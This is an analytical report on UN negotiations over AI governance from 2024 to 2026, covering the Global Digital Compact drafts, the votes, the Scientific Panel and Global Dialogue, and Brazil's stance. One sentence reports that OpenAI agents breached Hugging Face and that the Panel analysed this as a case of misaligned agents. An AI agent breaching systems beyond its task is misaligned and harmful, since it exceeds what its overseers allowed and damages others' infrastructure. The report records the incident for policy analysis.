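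Javier Surasky's commentary *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) lists the European Union, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand among those that had objected to the draft Compact by 16 July, breaking the silence procedure. He reports that the objections reopened the paragraphs on internet governance, AI governance and the follow-up to the Compact. Surasky followed the talks from outside and mixes up the sponsors of the two 2024 AI resolutions, so his account is useful mainly for who objected and when, and the drafts are a better source for wording.

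In July, the Group of 77's objection was the only one that covered Brazil, India and South Africa. Surasky describes disagreements within the group, so the objection does not show what any of the three countries wanted.

In late August the co-facilitators issued a fourth revision, and Surasky names Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India as the states that objected. India was thus the only one of the seven middle powers to oppose the draft in its own name. Delegations asked for earlier language on technology companies respecting the national laws of the countries where they operate, and for a mention of the ban on "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual phrase for sanctions that the Security Council has not approved. Surasky does not say which states made which request. India seems more likely to have made the one on national laws, since the other five states all faced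 Western sanctions and India did not.

According to Surasky, the co-facilitators received comments on more than 20 paragraphs but changed only one before passing the text on. He thought at the time that the Assembly might have to vote on it.

### Three disputed points

The table shows how the drafts changed on the UN's role, on money and on openness.

| Text | UN's role in AI governance | Money for capacity-building | Open models and data |
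|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | "central role" | Global fund, target of $100 million | Open-source software, open data; no AI models |
| Revision 1, 15 May | "vital role" | Global fund, initial $100 million | Open data; no AI models in the AI section |
| Revision 2, 26 June | "critical role" | Global fund, no amount | Open AI models and open training data |
| Revision 3, 11 July | "important role" | Secretary-General to suggest financing options | As in revision 2 |
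| Adopted text, 22 September | "important role" | Voluntary financing options, with the advisory body's fund in mind | Open AI models, also among the open-source goods that states will develop |

**The UN's role.** The co-facilitators began with "the central role of the UN in supporting international AI governance" and replaced "central" in every later version. The groups that broke the silence in July reopened the AI paragraphs, including the one with "important role", but that phrase remained in the adopted text. Surasky mentions clashes between the United States and China, and between both of them and the European Union, but does not say who objected to which adjective. The wording still mattered to governments in November 2026, when Russia's draft resolution again gave the UN a central role.

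Negotiators cut back the duties of the Compact's two new bodies, the Scientific Panel and the dialogue, removing the provisions closest to frontier AI risk. In the zero draft, the Panel would report every six months and "as necessary, provide early warning", while the dialogue would help make safety frameworks compatible and promote safety standards from the AI safety summits. By the third revision, the reporting schedule, the early warning and the safety standards were gone. The Panel was to promote scientific understanding, and the dialogue no longer had an annual schedule or a stated purpose.

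No available account attributes the cuts to a particular state. One possible reason for them is that most countries had not been invited to the safety summits, so a UN forum for spreading the summits' standards would have meant asking them to adopt rules that others had written. The first revision replaced the dialogue with a "contact group" of officials responsible for AI safety, a position that many governments did not have. The second revision brought back the dialogue and opened it to all member states. Governments restored an annual schedule for both bodies in resolution 79/325 the following year.

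The zero draft of the Global Digital Compact included a request for the Secretary-General to set up a global fund for AI capacity-building, financed by voluntary contributions, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. The second revision kept the fund but dropped the amount, and the third replaced the fund with an invitation to develop "innovative financing options". Surasky notes that the third revision also dropped a sentence on the "adequate, sufficient and predictable" resources needed to close digital divides.

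The Group of 77 was among those that rejected this version, and developing countries had an interest in the money. But Surasky does not list the financing paragraph among those that the objectors reopened, so it is uncertain whether they fought for the fund. The adopted paragraph, reproduced in the ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, is slightly stronger. In it, the Assembly "requests" the options instead of inviting them and tells the Secretary-General to take account of the advisory body's proposal for a fund. The paragraph also adds the word "voluntary", which protects rich countries from any obligation to pay. At the summit where leaders adopted the Compact, Google announced a $120 million fund for AI education, more than the UN target that the negotiators had dropped.

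On open models and data, successive drafts of the Global Digital Compact offered more to countries that do not build frontier models. The zero draft called for states to develop open-source software, platforms and standards. The second revision encouraged partnerships to widen access to "open AI models and systems, open training data and compute", and the third kept this wording. According to Just Security, the adopted text also included open AI models in its general commitment to open-source goods.

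The published accounts record no delegation opposing open models, although these models matter a great deal for frontier risk because neither the developer nor a government can take one back after release. The Compact's commitment to open-source goods includes the words "safe and secure" but no test for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. In 2024 a government could therefore support open models at the UN without having to make that decision.

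Data was more contentious. The first revision set 2030 as the date for consensus on common principles for governing data, and the second asked for talks on "international data governance arrangements". The third assigned the subject to a working group of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a smaller UN body. It also dropped the previous draft's passage, quoted by Surasky, on the "asymmetric concentrations of data" that uncoordinated rules had produced. Two days after the Compact's adoption, the Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, made the same complaint more strongly, telling the General Assembly that unequal control of technology was leading to "a true oligopoly of knowledge".

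### Which of the advisory body's recommendations survived

| Advisory body's recommendation | What the Compact contains |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A commitment to establish it, without a reporting schedule |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | A commitment to start it, without a frequency |
| Standards exchange | A call for standards organisations to work together |
| Capacity development network | Encouragement for partnerships, but no network |
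| Global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options |
| Global AI data framework | A working group on data governance in general |
| AI office | A request for a proposal for an office covering all digital technology |

The panel and the dialogue did best, but it is slightly misleading to say they "survived", because both were in the Compact's zero draft on 1 April, more than five months before the advisory body published its recommendations. The body's interim report had named only functions, including regular scientific assessment. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy served as the advisory body's secretariat, so ideas could easily have passed between the two processes in either direction. The financing paragraph is the clearest case of the body's influence, because it mentions the body by name. The negotiators must have written it before the final report came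 out or in the three days after.

The Compact does not include the proposal that governments share information about serious AI incidents. The proposal would have required little of governments and was directly relevant to frontier AI.

The Compact also did not settle how the new bodies would work. It asked the president of the Assembly to appoint two more co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to negotiate the terms. On the day of adoption, UN officials told the Assembly that they could not estimate the cost of the Panel and the Dialogue until states had settled those terms.

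### Russia's amendment and the vote of 22 September 2024

The Compact was an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader declaration on the UN's work, and the Assembly had to adopt the two together at the Summit of the Future in New York. An earlier resolution said that states should agree on the Pact in advance by consensus, but Russia maintained that they had not. The outcome was so uncertain that Guterres had prepared three speeches, one for approval, one for rejection and one for an unclear result, according to the Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future*.

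When the meeting opened, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, asked for more negotiations and, failing that, introduced an amendment. According to the minutes (UN General Assembly, *3rd plenary meeting*, 2024), the amendment would have added the principle that the UN does not interfere in states' internal affairs and stressed the role of governments in UN decisions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) lists Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors. Vershinin said that Russia particularly disliked the provisions on disarmament, non-governmental organisations and the UN human rights office. He did not object to the AI paragraphs themselves, but stressing the role of governments could have weakened the role of companies and researchers in the Global Dialogue.

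The Republic of the Congo then spoke for the African Group and proposed that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Under the Assembly's rules, two delegations may speak for such a motion and two against it before an immediate vote. Mexico and Cameroon supported the motion. Mexico argued that nobody had raised the amendment's text during the negotiations. It said that it too would have liked to change the Pact but considered the draft the best result possible. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, replied that the co-facilitators had ignored the substance of the amendment when delegations did raise it, and called the motion a manoeuvre by Western states. Belarus also opposed the motion.

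The Assembly adopted the motion by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Brazil, India, South Africa, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Türkiye were among those in favour. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against. China, Pakistan, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Cuba were among the abstainers, so the BRICS group split three ways.

Forty-two African states voted for the motion, which makes Venezuela's description of it as Western hard to accept. Sudan was the only African state to vote against it, and Algeria abstained. The other ten did not vote, including Burkina Faso, which co-sponsored Russia's resolution on AI governance two years later.

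The Assembly never voted on the amendment itself, although some accounts say that 143 states voted against it. A government could support the motion simply to protect months of negotiation from a last-minute change, so the vote does not show that the 143 states liked the Compact's paragraphs on AI.

The Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, then asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact. Nobody called for a vote, and the Pact and the Compact passed. Vershinin had said that Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus if the amendment failed, and CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now* reports that both Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact. Argentina is missing from the voting list on the African motion, so its dissociation shows its view more clearly than anything it did that morning.

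Russia could have stopped the text only by persuading a majority of the Assembly to keep negotiating or to amend the draft so heavily that its supporters gave up on it. Forcing a vote on the Pact would have ended the appearance of consensus, but judging by the 143 votes, the Pact would probably still have passed.

India's conduct is the most informative of the three. In August it objected to the Compact alongside Russia, Iran and Syria, but in September it voted with the African Group against them. It evidently preferred accepting an agreement that may have lacked some of the language it wanted over reopening negotiations led by Russia.

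## How states designed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI in the Global Digital Compact but did not settle who would choose the experts, who would pay, or what the dialogue would produce. In November 2024 the General Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, asked the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, to lead talks on these questions, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The talks ran from January 2025 until 26 August, when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325.

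The co-facilitators published their drafts without showing which delegation had asked for which words. In *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations that the second revision drew on member states' edits and "bridging proposals" meant to settle disagreements. Comparing the drafts with governments' public statements is therefore the best way to find out who pressed for a change. The Group of 77 (G77) left the fullest record. Iraq read out its statements and Kenya negotiated on its behalf. Of the seven middle powers compared earlier, all but Mexico and Türkiye belong to the group.

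### What the Group of 77 asked for

The G77 wanted a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq read on 19 February, proposed that government representatives form the Panel's plenary and that member states elect its bureau, or steering group. Independent scientists would do the assessments in working groups. The Panel would publish annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports, and could commission its own studies.

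Governments approve the summaries of major IPCC reports line by line. The G77 did not ask for that power in its statements, but a plenary of governments might well have claimed it, and the United States and China would have had seats in that plenary.

The G77 also listed topics for the Panel, with five under opportunities, two under governance and only one under risks, "potential risks of emerging systems". It did not present the list as complete, and a joint text cannot show how much any one member worried about frontier AI. In March the G77 added that the Panel and the Dialogue should stay focused on sustainable development.

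The group wanted the Dialogue to produce results such as policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. It wanted governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards in one track, and companies, academics and civil society to discuss technical and ethical questions in another. The European Union had different priorities. According to the UN summary of the adoption meeting, Denmark said on the EU's behalf that the bloc had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and the participation of non-governmental groups in the Dialogue.

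### How the drafts changed

The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the first document, was dated 28 February and summed up what delegations had said. It had the Panel doing horizon scanning and offering "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". Negotiators had cut an early-warning role from the Compact a year before, so at least one delegation had presumably brought the idea back. The zero draft of 19 March did not use the phrase "early warnings" in the Panel's main task, but it mentioned AI's "capabilities" and "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements". A response by the business organisation ICC (2025) preserves the paragraph.

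By the second revision, the draft no longer included early warning, capabilities or rapid advancements. The Panel would synthesise existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts in one annual report, with thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". It would not commission studies, although the G77 had wanted it to, and its mandate did not let it test models or demand information from the companies that build them.

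The table follows the main disputed points from the second revision to the adopted text.

| Point | Revision 2, 4 June | Revision 3, 24 June | Revision 4, 17 July | Adopted text, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Preamble notes that the Compact covers the non-military domain | Resolution "does not touch" military AI | Resolution and the activities of both bodies limited to the non-military domain | As in revision 4 |
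| Government nominations to the Panel | Due consideration, alongside other nominations | As in revision 2 | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Same, with contributions made public | As in revision 3 | As in revision 3 |
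| Panel's reports | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Same | Same | Same |
| Outcome of the process (paragraph 8) | A chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Compact | A separate resolution on AI governance | A negotiated declaration | Consultations to agree "common understandings" |

**Military AI.** The second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* described only the Compact as non-military, which left some room to argue about the scope of the new bodies. The third revision excluded military AI from the resolution, and the fourth also excluded it from the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. The published record does not show who asked for the tighter wording.

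**Choosing the experts.** The February paper proposed a selection committee, which the G77 "strongly" rejected in March because it wanted member states to elect the bureau. The zero draft had a 20-member expert committee, appointed by the Secretary-General, and a second body of 40 people, according to the news item *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The second revision replaced these with a single panel of 40. The Secretary-General would recommend members after an open call, and the Assembly would appoint them. This gave governments final approval of the list but not the seats the G77 had wanted for them.

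Member states also nearly lost their formal role in nominating candidates. The UN's published version of the fourth revision did not mention nominations by member states, but the final text restored "due consideration" for them. The G77 probably pressed for this change, since it later named participation in nominations among its core priorities.

States also reversed course on the limit on members. The fourth revision limited members only by affiliation, which would have allowed a dozen Americans, each from a different company or university. The adopted version, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), allows no more than two members per country, so the United States and China can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them. It also requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the second revision had only encouraged.

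Under every version, the Secretary-General was to provide staff "within existing resources", meaning without new money from the UN budget. Donors would pay for anything more, including travel for delegates from poorer countries. The G77 had asked in March for full transparency about funding, and the third revision required donors' contributions to be public. This did not make the funding more certain, and Zambia complained about that when it abstained on Russia's draft in November 2026.

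The G77 did better on capacity-building. The second revision listed "capacity gaps" among the Dialogue's topics without further detail. The third added access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills, and a new paragraph asking UN agencies to help. It also added open-source software and open AI models as a topic. But the third revision had the Dialogue alternate between Geneva and New York, although the group had asked that it not move each year because moving makes attendance harder for developing countries.

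**Advice on policy.** The Panel's work is meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which resembles the IPCC's description of its own work. The Panel may describe a danger and the evidence on possible remedies, but may not tell governments which remedy to adopt. The G77 had asked for assessments of AI governance as well as of risks and opportunities, and repeated the request in February 2026, but the Assembly left governance out of the Panel's list of subjects. This wording has not changed since the second revision, so states either agreed on it early or had little appetite for reopening it.

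Paragraph 8 of the draft determined whether the Dialogue would lead to a negotiated text. The second revision would have given AI a "substantive chapter" in the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027. The third called for two new co-facilitators to lead consultations on a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, to be adopted before the review. CADE, a project that followed the talks, described this proposal as contentious in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The fourth revision replaced the resolution with a declaration that governments would negotiate and any other interested group could endorse.

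On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put the fourth revision under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. They issued a fifth revision on 1 August, according to a list of the documents reposted in *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), so at least one delegation had probably objected.

The differences between the fourth revision and the adopted text are the best clue to the objections. The adopted text dropped the declaration. Instead, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue would consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" about which parts of AI governance should come first. The G77 had wanted a stronger outcome, but it had also wanted government nominations, which the adopted text restored. Since one change went against the group and the other favoured it, the objections probably came from more than one side, and the two changes may have been a trade. The objectors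 and the terms of any trade do not appear in the available record.

### Adoption and the G77's reservation

The Assembly's president formally submitted the final draft of the AI resolution, so its sponsorship doesn't show which states wanted it most. The Assembly adopted it without a vote. The United States could have forced one, as it did in the same meeting on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text.

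Iraq told the Assembly that the G77 was "pleased to join consensus", but that the group's flexibility should not be misconstrued as "a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". It listed those priorities, in order, as capacity-building, participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and continuity for both bodies.

The G77 had done reasonably well on the first two points. The Assembly had weakened the outcome on the third since June. On continuity, it had decided only that it "may" consider the future of both bodies at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The reservation was most likely about the third point and continuity, and it gives the G77 grounds to reopen both in the review.

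The group's regret came six months later and concerned the American decision to call a vote on the Panel's members.

### The vote on the Panel's 40 members

The Secretary-General chose 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

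According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body has the power to regulate. She objected to the UN dealing with the subject at all, so Washington would probably not have accepted a stronger mandate.

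Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia, citing the expert's links to a leading state-owned bank and a possible conflict of interest. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such conflicts but does not disqualify those who have them. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine had to withhold support from all 40 candidates to register its objection to one. Mexico regretted the request for a vote on the whole list and praised the balance of the selection.

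Uruguay, which had taken over as the G77's speaker, told the Assembly that the group supported the Secretary-General's list and "regrets that a vote has been called". But two G77 members, Paraguay and Tunisia, were among the four states that did not vote in favour. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

None of the seven middle powers voted against the list or abstained. However, 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, and published accounts name only the states that opposed the list or abstained, so it is unclear whether Brazil, India and South Africa each voted yes.

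The UN publishes the members' names on the Panel's website. A Brazilian, Indian or South African expert's membership would be poor evidence of their government's position, because members serve in a personal capacity and many candidates applied through the open call. On the day of the vote, China asked that the Panel treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which is much better evidence of what a government wanted from the Panel.

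### The Panel's first findings

The Panel briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 and presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July. It chose Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, which meets the requirement for one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its findings on frontier AI. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The Panel also said that policymakers need evidence to act, but that it may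 be too late once the evidence is clear.

The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work on evidence. They had little choice, because the Assembly had already ruled out prescriptive reports. This disadvantages governments without their own AI experts, which learn from the Panel that control methods are lagging but not what to ask of AI companies.

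The Panel's influence depends on its independence, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it has yet to explain how it understands, protects and demonstrates that independence. Britain had raised a similar point in February, when it urged the members to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. This matters to middle powers in negotiations because a government that dislikes a finding on frontier risk will look for reasons to dismiss the people who made it.

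As of July, the Panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work. It then published an analysis of the OpenAI agents that had breached Hugging Face, its most direct treatment of misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue a task in ways their developers did not intend. The Panel did not need any government's approval because it can issue briefs "as it deems necessary". The Assembly had not given it an early-warning role, but this freedom lets it do some of the same work once an incident is public.

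### The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the meeting. Attendance estimates range from 2,200 to more than 4,200, perhaps because some counts include everyone who registered. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

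The co-chairs had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking is the clearest evidence from the process of how governments ordered their priorities, although it doesn't separate the answers of Brazil or India from those of other states. A government that ranked capacity-building first may also care about safety but think the UN is a better place to ask for computing power and training.

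The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI; the AI divide; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and oversight. The co-chairs' summary of 8 September identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds promise for development if states weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
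- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so these countries need investment and cooperation.
- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Governing AI takes joint work by governments, companies and others, and the UN is well placed to host it because every country can take part.

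None of the four areas mentions frontier models, biological or cyber misuse, or loss of control. "Risks" appears once, in general terms, and child protection is the only specific safety issue named. The list covers only what the co-chairs thought delegations broadly agreed on, so a subject could be missing because governments disagreed about it or because few of them raised it.

*Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, *EJIL: Talk!*, 2026), an analysis of the national statements, suggests that participants often called for coordination but said very little about where states might prevent AI from becoming a risk to peace and security. The resolution's exclusion of military AI may have discouraged proposals on this. Access to AI was the theme that united the speakers, and the three legal scholars thought it the most likely to produce commitments.

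Stronger ideas on control came from outside government. Civil society, academic and industry representatives met after the Dialogue and discussed "redlines" for AI and a principle of controllability, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

The co-chairs also recorded disagreement over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

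Statements differed on human rights, although the co-chairs listed it as one of the four areas of convergence. Ayalew and colleagues found no mention of human rights in the statements of the G77, Türkiye or Japan, but explicit references in those of the European Union, Australia and Uruguay. Uruguay had spoken for the G77 in February, but its own statement contained a commitment on human rights that the group's did not. The co-chairs had some basis for their listing, because the Assembly had included human rights among the Dialogue's topics without a vote.

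### A forum without power to negotiate

Critics see the Dialogue as a conference that cannot negotiate. Its annual session lasts at most two days, its co-chairs write a summary that nobody votes on, and governments arrive with prepared statements. Before Geneva, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against this and proposed six outcomes for the first two sessions, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. The co-chairs did not list such a framework among the areas of convergence. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussions complained that UN forums let people exchange views without showing how those views affect the result.

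Defenders reply that a universal forum with a weak mandate was the only form that every state would accept. The drafts of resolution 79/325 support this. Those from the summer of 2025 included first a resolution and then a declaration, but the text that passed without a vote contained neither. The United States also objected in February 2026 even to a panel that cannot recommend policy, which supports the defenders' argument too. The weak forum did bring in countries that had no part in the earlier AI initiatives. The other bodies that governments promoted in 2026 are much smaller. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and the American-led Pax Silica initiative on technology supply chains had 24 signatories.

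This reply explains why states chose the design but does less to justify it. The Assembly does not need every state to agree, as the 117 votes for the Panel's members showed, and the G77 had wanted a Dialogue that produced policy recommendations. States could have adopted a stronger text by majority but chose unanimity. For frontier AI, however, a majority vote over US objections might have achieved little, because the US government has the most influence over the companies concerned. The Center on International Cooperation describes the same difficulty as a tension between the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy and the need to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

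The Dialogue has some negotiating role. Paragraph 8 requires the next co-chairs to seek an agreement among governments, which the first pair did not have to do.

### The second Dialogue in New York

On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They will hold the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. Their consultations on "common understandings" will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, scheduled for September 2027.

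This gives them less than a year to turn the broad areas of agreement from Geneva into priorities that governments will endorse. South Korea has relevant experience, having hosted an AI safety summit in 2024 and co-led the UN's resolutions on military AI. The Assembly did not define "common understanding", name the priority areas or say what should happen if governments fail to agree. If enough delegations ask, the list could therefore include frontier AI, as well as the concerns about computing power and access that most governments put first.

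Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July discussion among policy specialists doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving models whose weights anyone can download. Some also said that the Panel has a three-year term, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. Under the resolution, the Dialogue is in fact held every year, but the Assembly fixed venues only for 2026 and 2027, and governments may decide at the review whether either body continues.

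## Brazil's position

Brazil negotiated the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue through the Group of 77, so the drafts show little about its own preferences. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's public statements are better evidence. He raised AI in the General Assembly's general debate in 2024, 2025 and 2026. He discussed it at greatest length on 19 February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi that India hosted outside the UN.

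Lula consistently argued that AI governance should be based in the UN and that too few companies and countries control the technology. He also wants developing countries to share in its benefits and governments to remain free to set their own rules. These aims can conflict, because a UN agreement strong enough to restrain the largest AI companies would probably also limit what governments could decide for themselves.

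### Why Brazil wants AI governance in the UN

In New Delhi, Lula said Brazil had adopted a declaration on AI with the other BRICS countries, joined China's initiative for a new international organisation on AI, and held talks with the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7 group of rich democracies. He said none of these forums "replaces the universality of the United Nations", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026). He praised the Scientific Panel as the first global scientific body on AI, and the Global Digital Compact for making it possible. ANBA's *Brazil’s Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* (2026) summed up the speech as a call for the UN to lead AI governance.

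Brazil's preference for the UN does not rule out smaller groups. Lula's remark does not show whether Brazil was among the 29 countries that signed the agreement for China's organisation in July.

Within the UN, Brazil has preferred the General Assembly to the Security Council as the forum for discussing AI. Brazil held an elected seat on the Council when it first met on AI in July 2023, and its ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, said there that AI was mostly a civilian technology and that it was too early to treat it mainly as a matter of peace and security. He wanted the Council to be ready to respond to incidents but to leave the long-term discussion to the Assembly. Brazil has no veto in the Council and has sought a permanent seat there for decades, so it also had an institutional interest in favoring the Assembly.

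Lula has become more critical of the UN itself. In September 2026 he told the General Assembly that the UN's credibility had "never been so low" (*President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly*, translation published by Lula da Silva and Fox, 2026). He blamed the Security Council for not doing its job.

Lula has also complained that UN agreements are too weak. At the summit that adopted the Compact in 2024, he welcomed its progress on digital governance but said that "we still lack ambition and boldness" (Agência Brasil, 2024). Two days later he told the General Assembly that the difficulty of adopting the Pact for the Future showed how far states' ability to negotiate had declined (United Nations, *Discurso de abertura da 79ª Assembleia Geral da ONU*, 2024, in Portuguese). Brazil nevertheless voted for the African motion that protected the Pact from Russia's amendment. A year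 later, according to Rev's English transcript, Lula said that Brazil wanted to reduce the risks of AI through multilateral governance in line with the Compact.

On this record, Brazil seems to accept weak agreements and then ask for stronger ones. That approach is useful in a broker, though Lula has said more about the shortcomings of UN texts than about what a stronger AI text should contain.

### The complaint about concentrated power

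In 2024, Lula complained of an "oligopoly of knowledge" and said that control was passing to a small number of people and companies based in an even smaller number of countries, according to O Jacaré (2024), a Brazilian news site. In New Delhi, he said that computing power, infrastructure and capital were concentrated in a few countries and companies, and that a few conglomerates took the data of Brazilian citizens, firms and public bodies without creating equivalent value or income in Brazil. He argued that when a few control the algorithms and digital infrastructure, the result is domination, not innovation.

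Lula's criticism had sharpened by September 2026. Brasil de Fato's *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026) quotes him as saying that "techno-oligarchs" want neoliberalism without rules. Xinhua's *Lula advierte de crisis de credibilidad de ONU y pide multilateralismo* (2026) reports that he asked the Assembly to regulate large technology companies and AI, and warned against developing technology without rules, transparency or ethical limits.

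Some of the companies he criticises also build frontier models, but his complaint is mostly about their economic and political power. In New Delhi he objected to a business model that depends on personal data and on content that feeds political extremism. Rules that met this objection could cover privacy, competition and online content without requiring developers to test whether their next model can help someone attack a computer network. Support in Brasília for regulating "Big Tech" therefore does not necessarily mean support for controls on frontier AI.

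The complaint also puts Brazil at odds with Washington. Lula and President Donald Trump spoke one after the other in September 2026 and disagreed on several subjects, including AI regulation, according to *Lula x Trump* (Pizarro, 2026), an article for the Brazilian investigative outlet Agência Pública. Any agreement on frontier AI will need American cooperation, and Lula's attacks on American technology companies at the Assembly may make that cooperation harder to obtain.

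### What Brazil means by access

In New Delhi, Lula described access to AI partly as a problem of basic services. He cited a figure from the UN's International Telecommunication Union that 2.6 billion people are offline, and estimates that 660 million will still lack electricity in 2030. In 2024 he had proposed global governance that would spread the benefits of AI and strengthen cultural diversity.

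Brazil's situation differs from that of the poorest countries. It leads Latin America in adopting AI and by some measures is the world's second- or third-largest user of ChatGPT, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle* (2026). Brazilians can already use foreign models, but the government lacks the capacity to build its own. It launched a national AI plan in 2025, and Lula said in New Delhi that Congress was considering measures to attract investment in data centres.

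While campaigning for re-election on 5 September 2026, President Lula said that he did not want to depend on China and the United States and that Brazil wanted AI in Portuguese, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula* (2026).

In a negotiation, a small country may be content with cheap access to a foreign model, training for its officials and help after a cyberattack. Brazil would have more use for computing power, technology transfer and open models that its engineers can adapt. Of these, open models are the hardest to combine with strict control of frontier AI.

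### Sovereignty as a claim against companies and governments

Lula often uses the term digital sovereignty to mean the power of Brazilian courts over foreign companies. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court suspended the social network X after the company defied its orders. The following month Lula told the General Assembly that Brazil would not be intimidated by platforms "that consider themselves above the law". He added that sovereignty includes the right to make laws, settle disputes and enforce rules in the digital environment, according to the English text on un.koenvangilst.nl, an unofficial collection of UN speeches.

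Lula also uses "sovereignty" to mean each country choosing its own path. In June 2026 he asked for multilateral AI governance and argued that countries should have the conditions to decide how their technology develops, according to Inversor Latam's *Lula pide la gobernanza multilateral de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). He had already asked in New Delhi for governance that respects the "diversity of national trajectories".

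Brazil's domestic AI bill helps explain its position. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, and in February 2026 Lula said that Congress was still debating it. It sorts AI systems by risk, gives Brazilian authorities the power to supervise them, and protects artists and authors whose work companies use to train models. A government preparing its own law has reason to want international rules that leave room for it. In New Delhi, Lula named protecting creative industries as one reason for regulating large technology companies.

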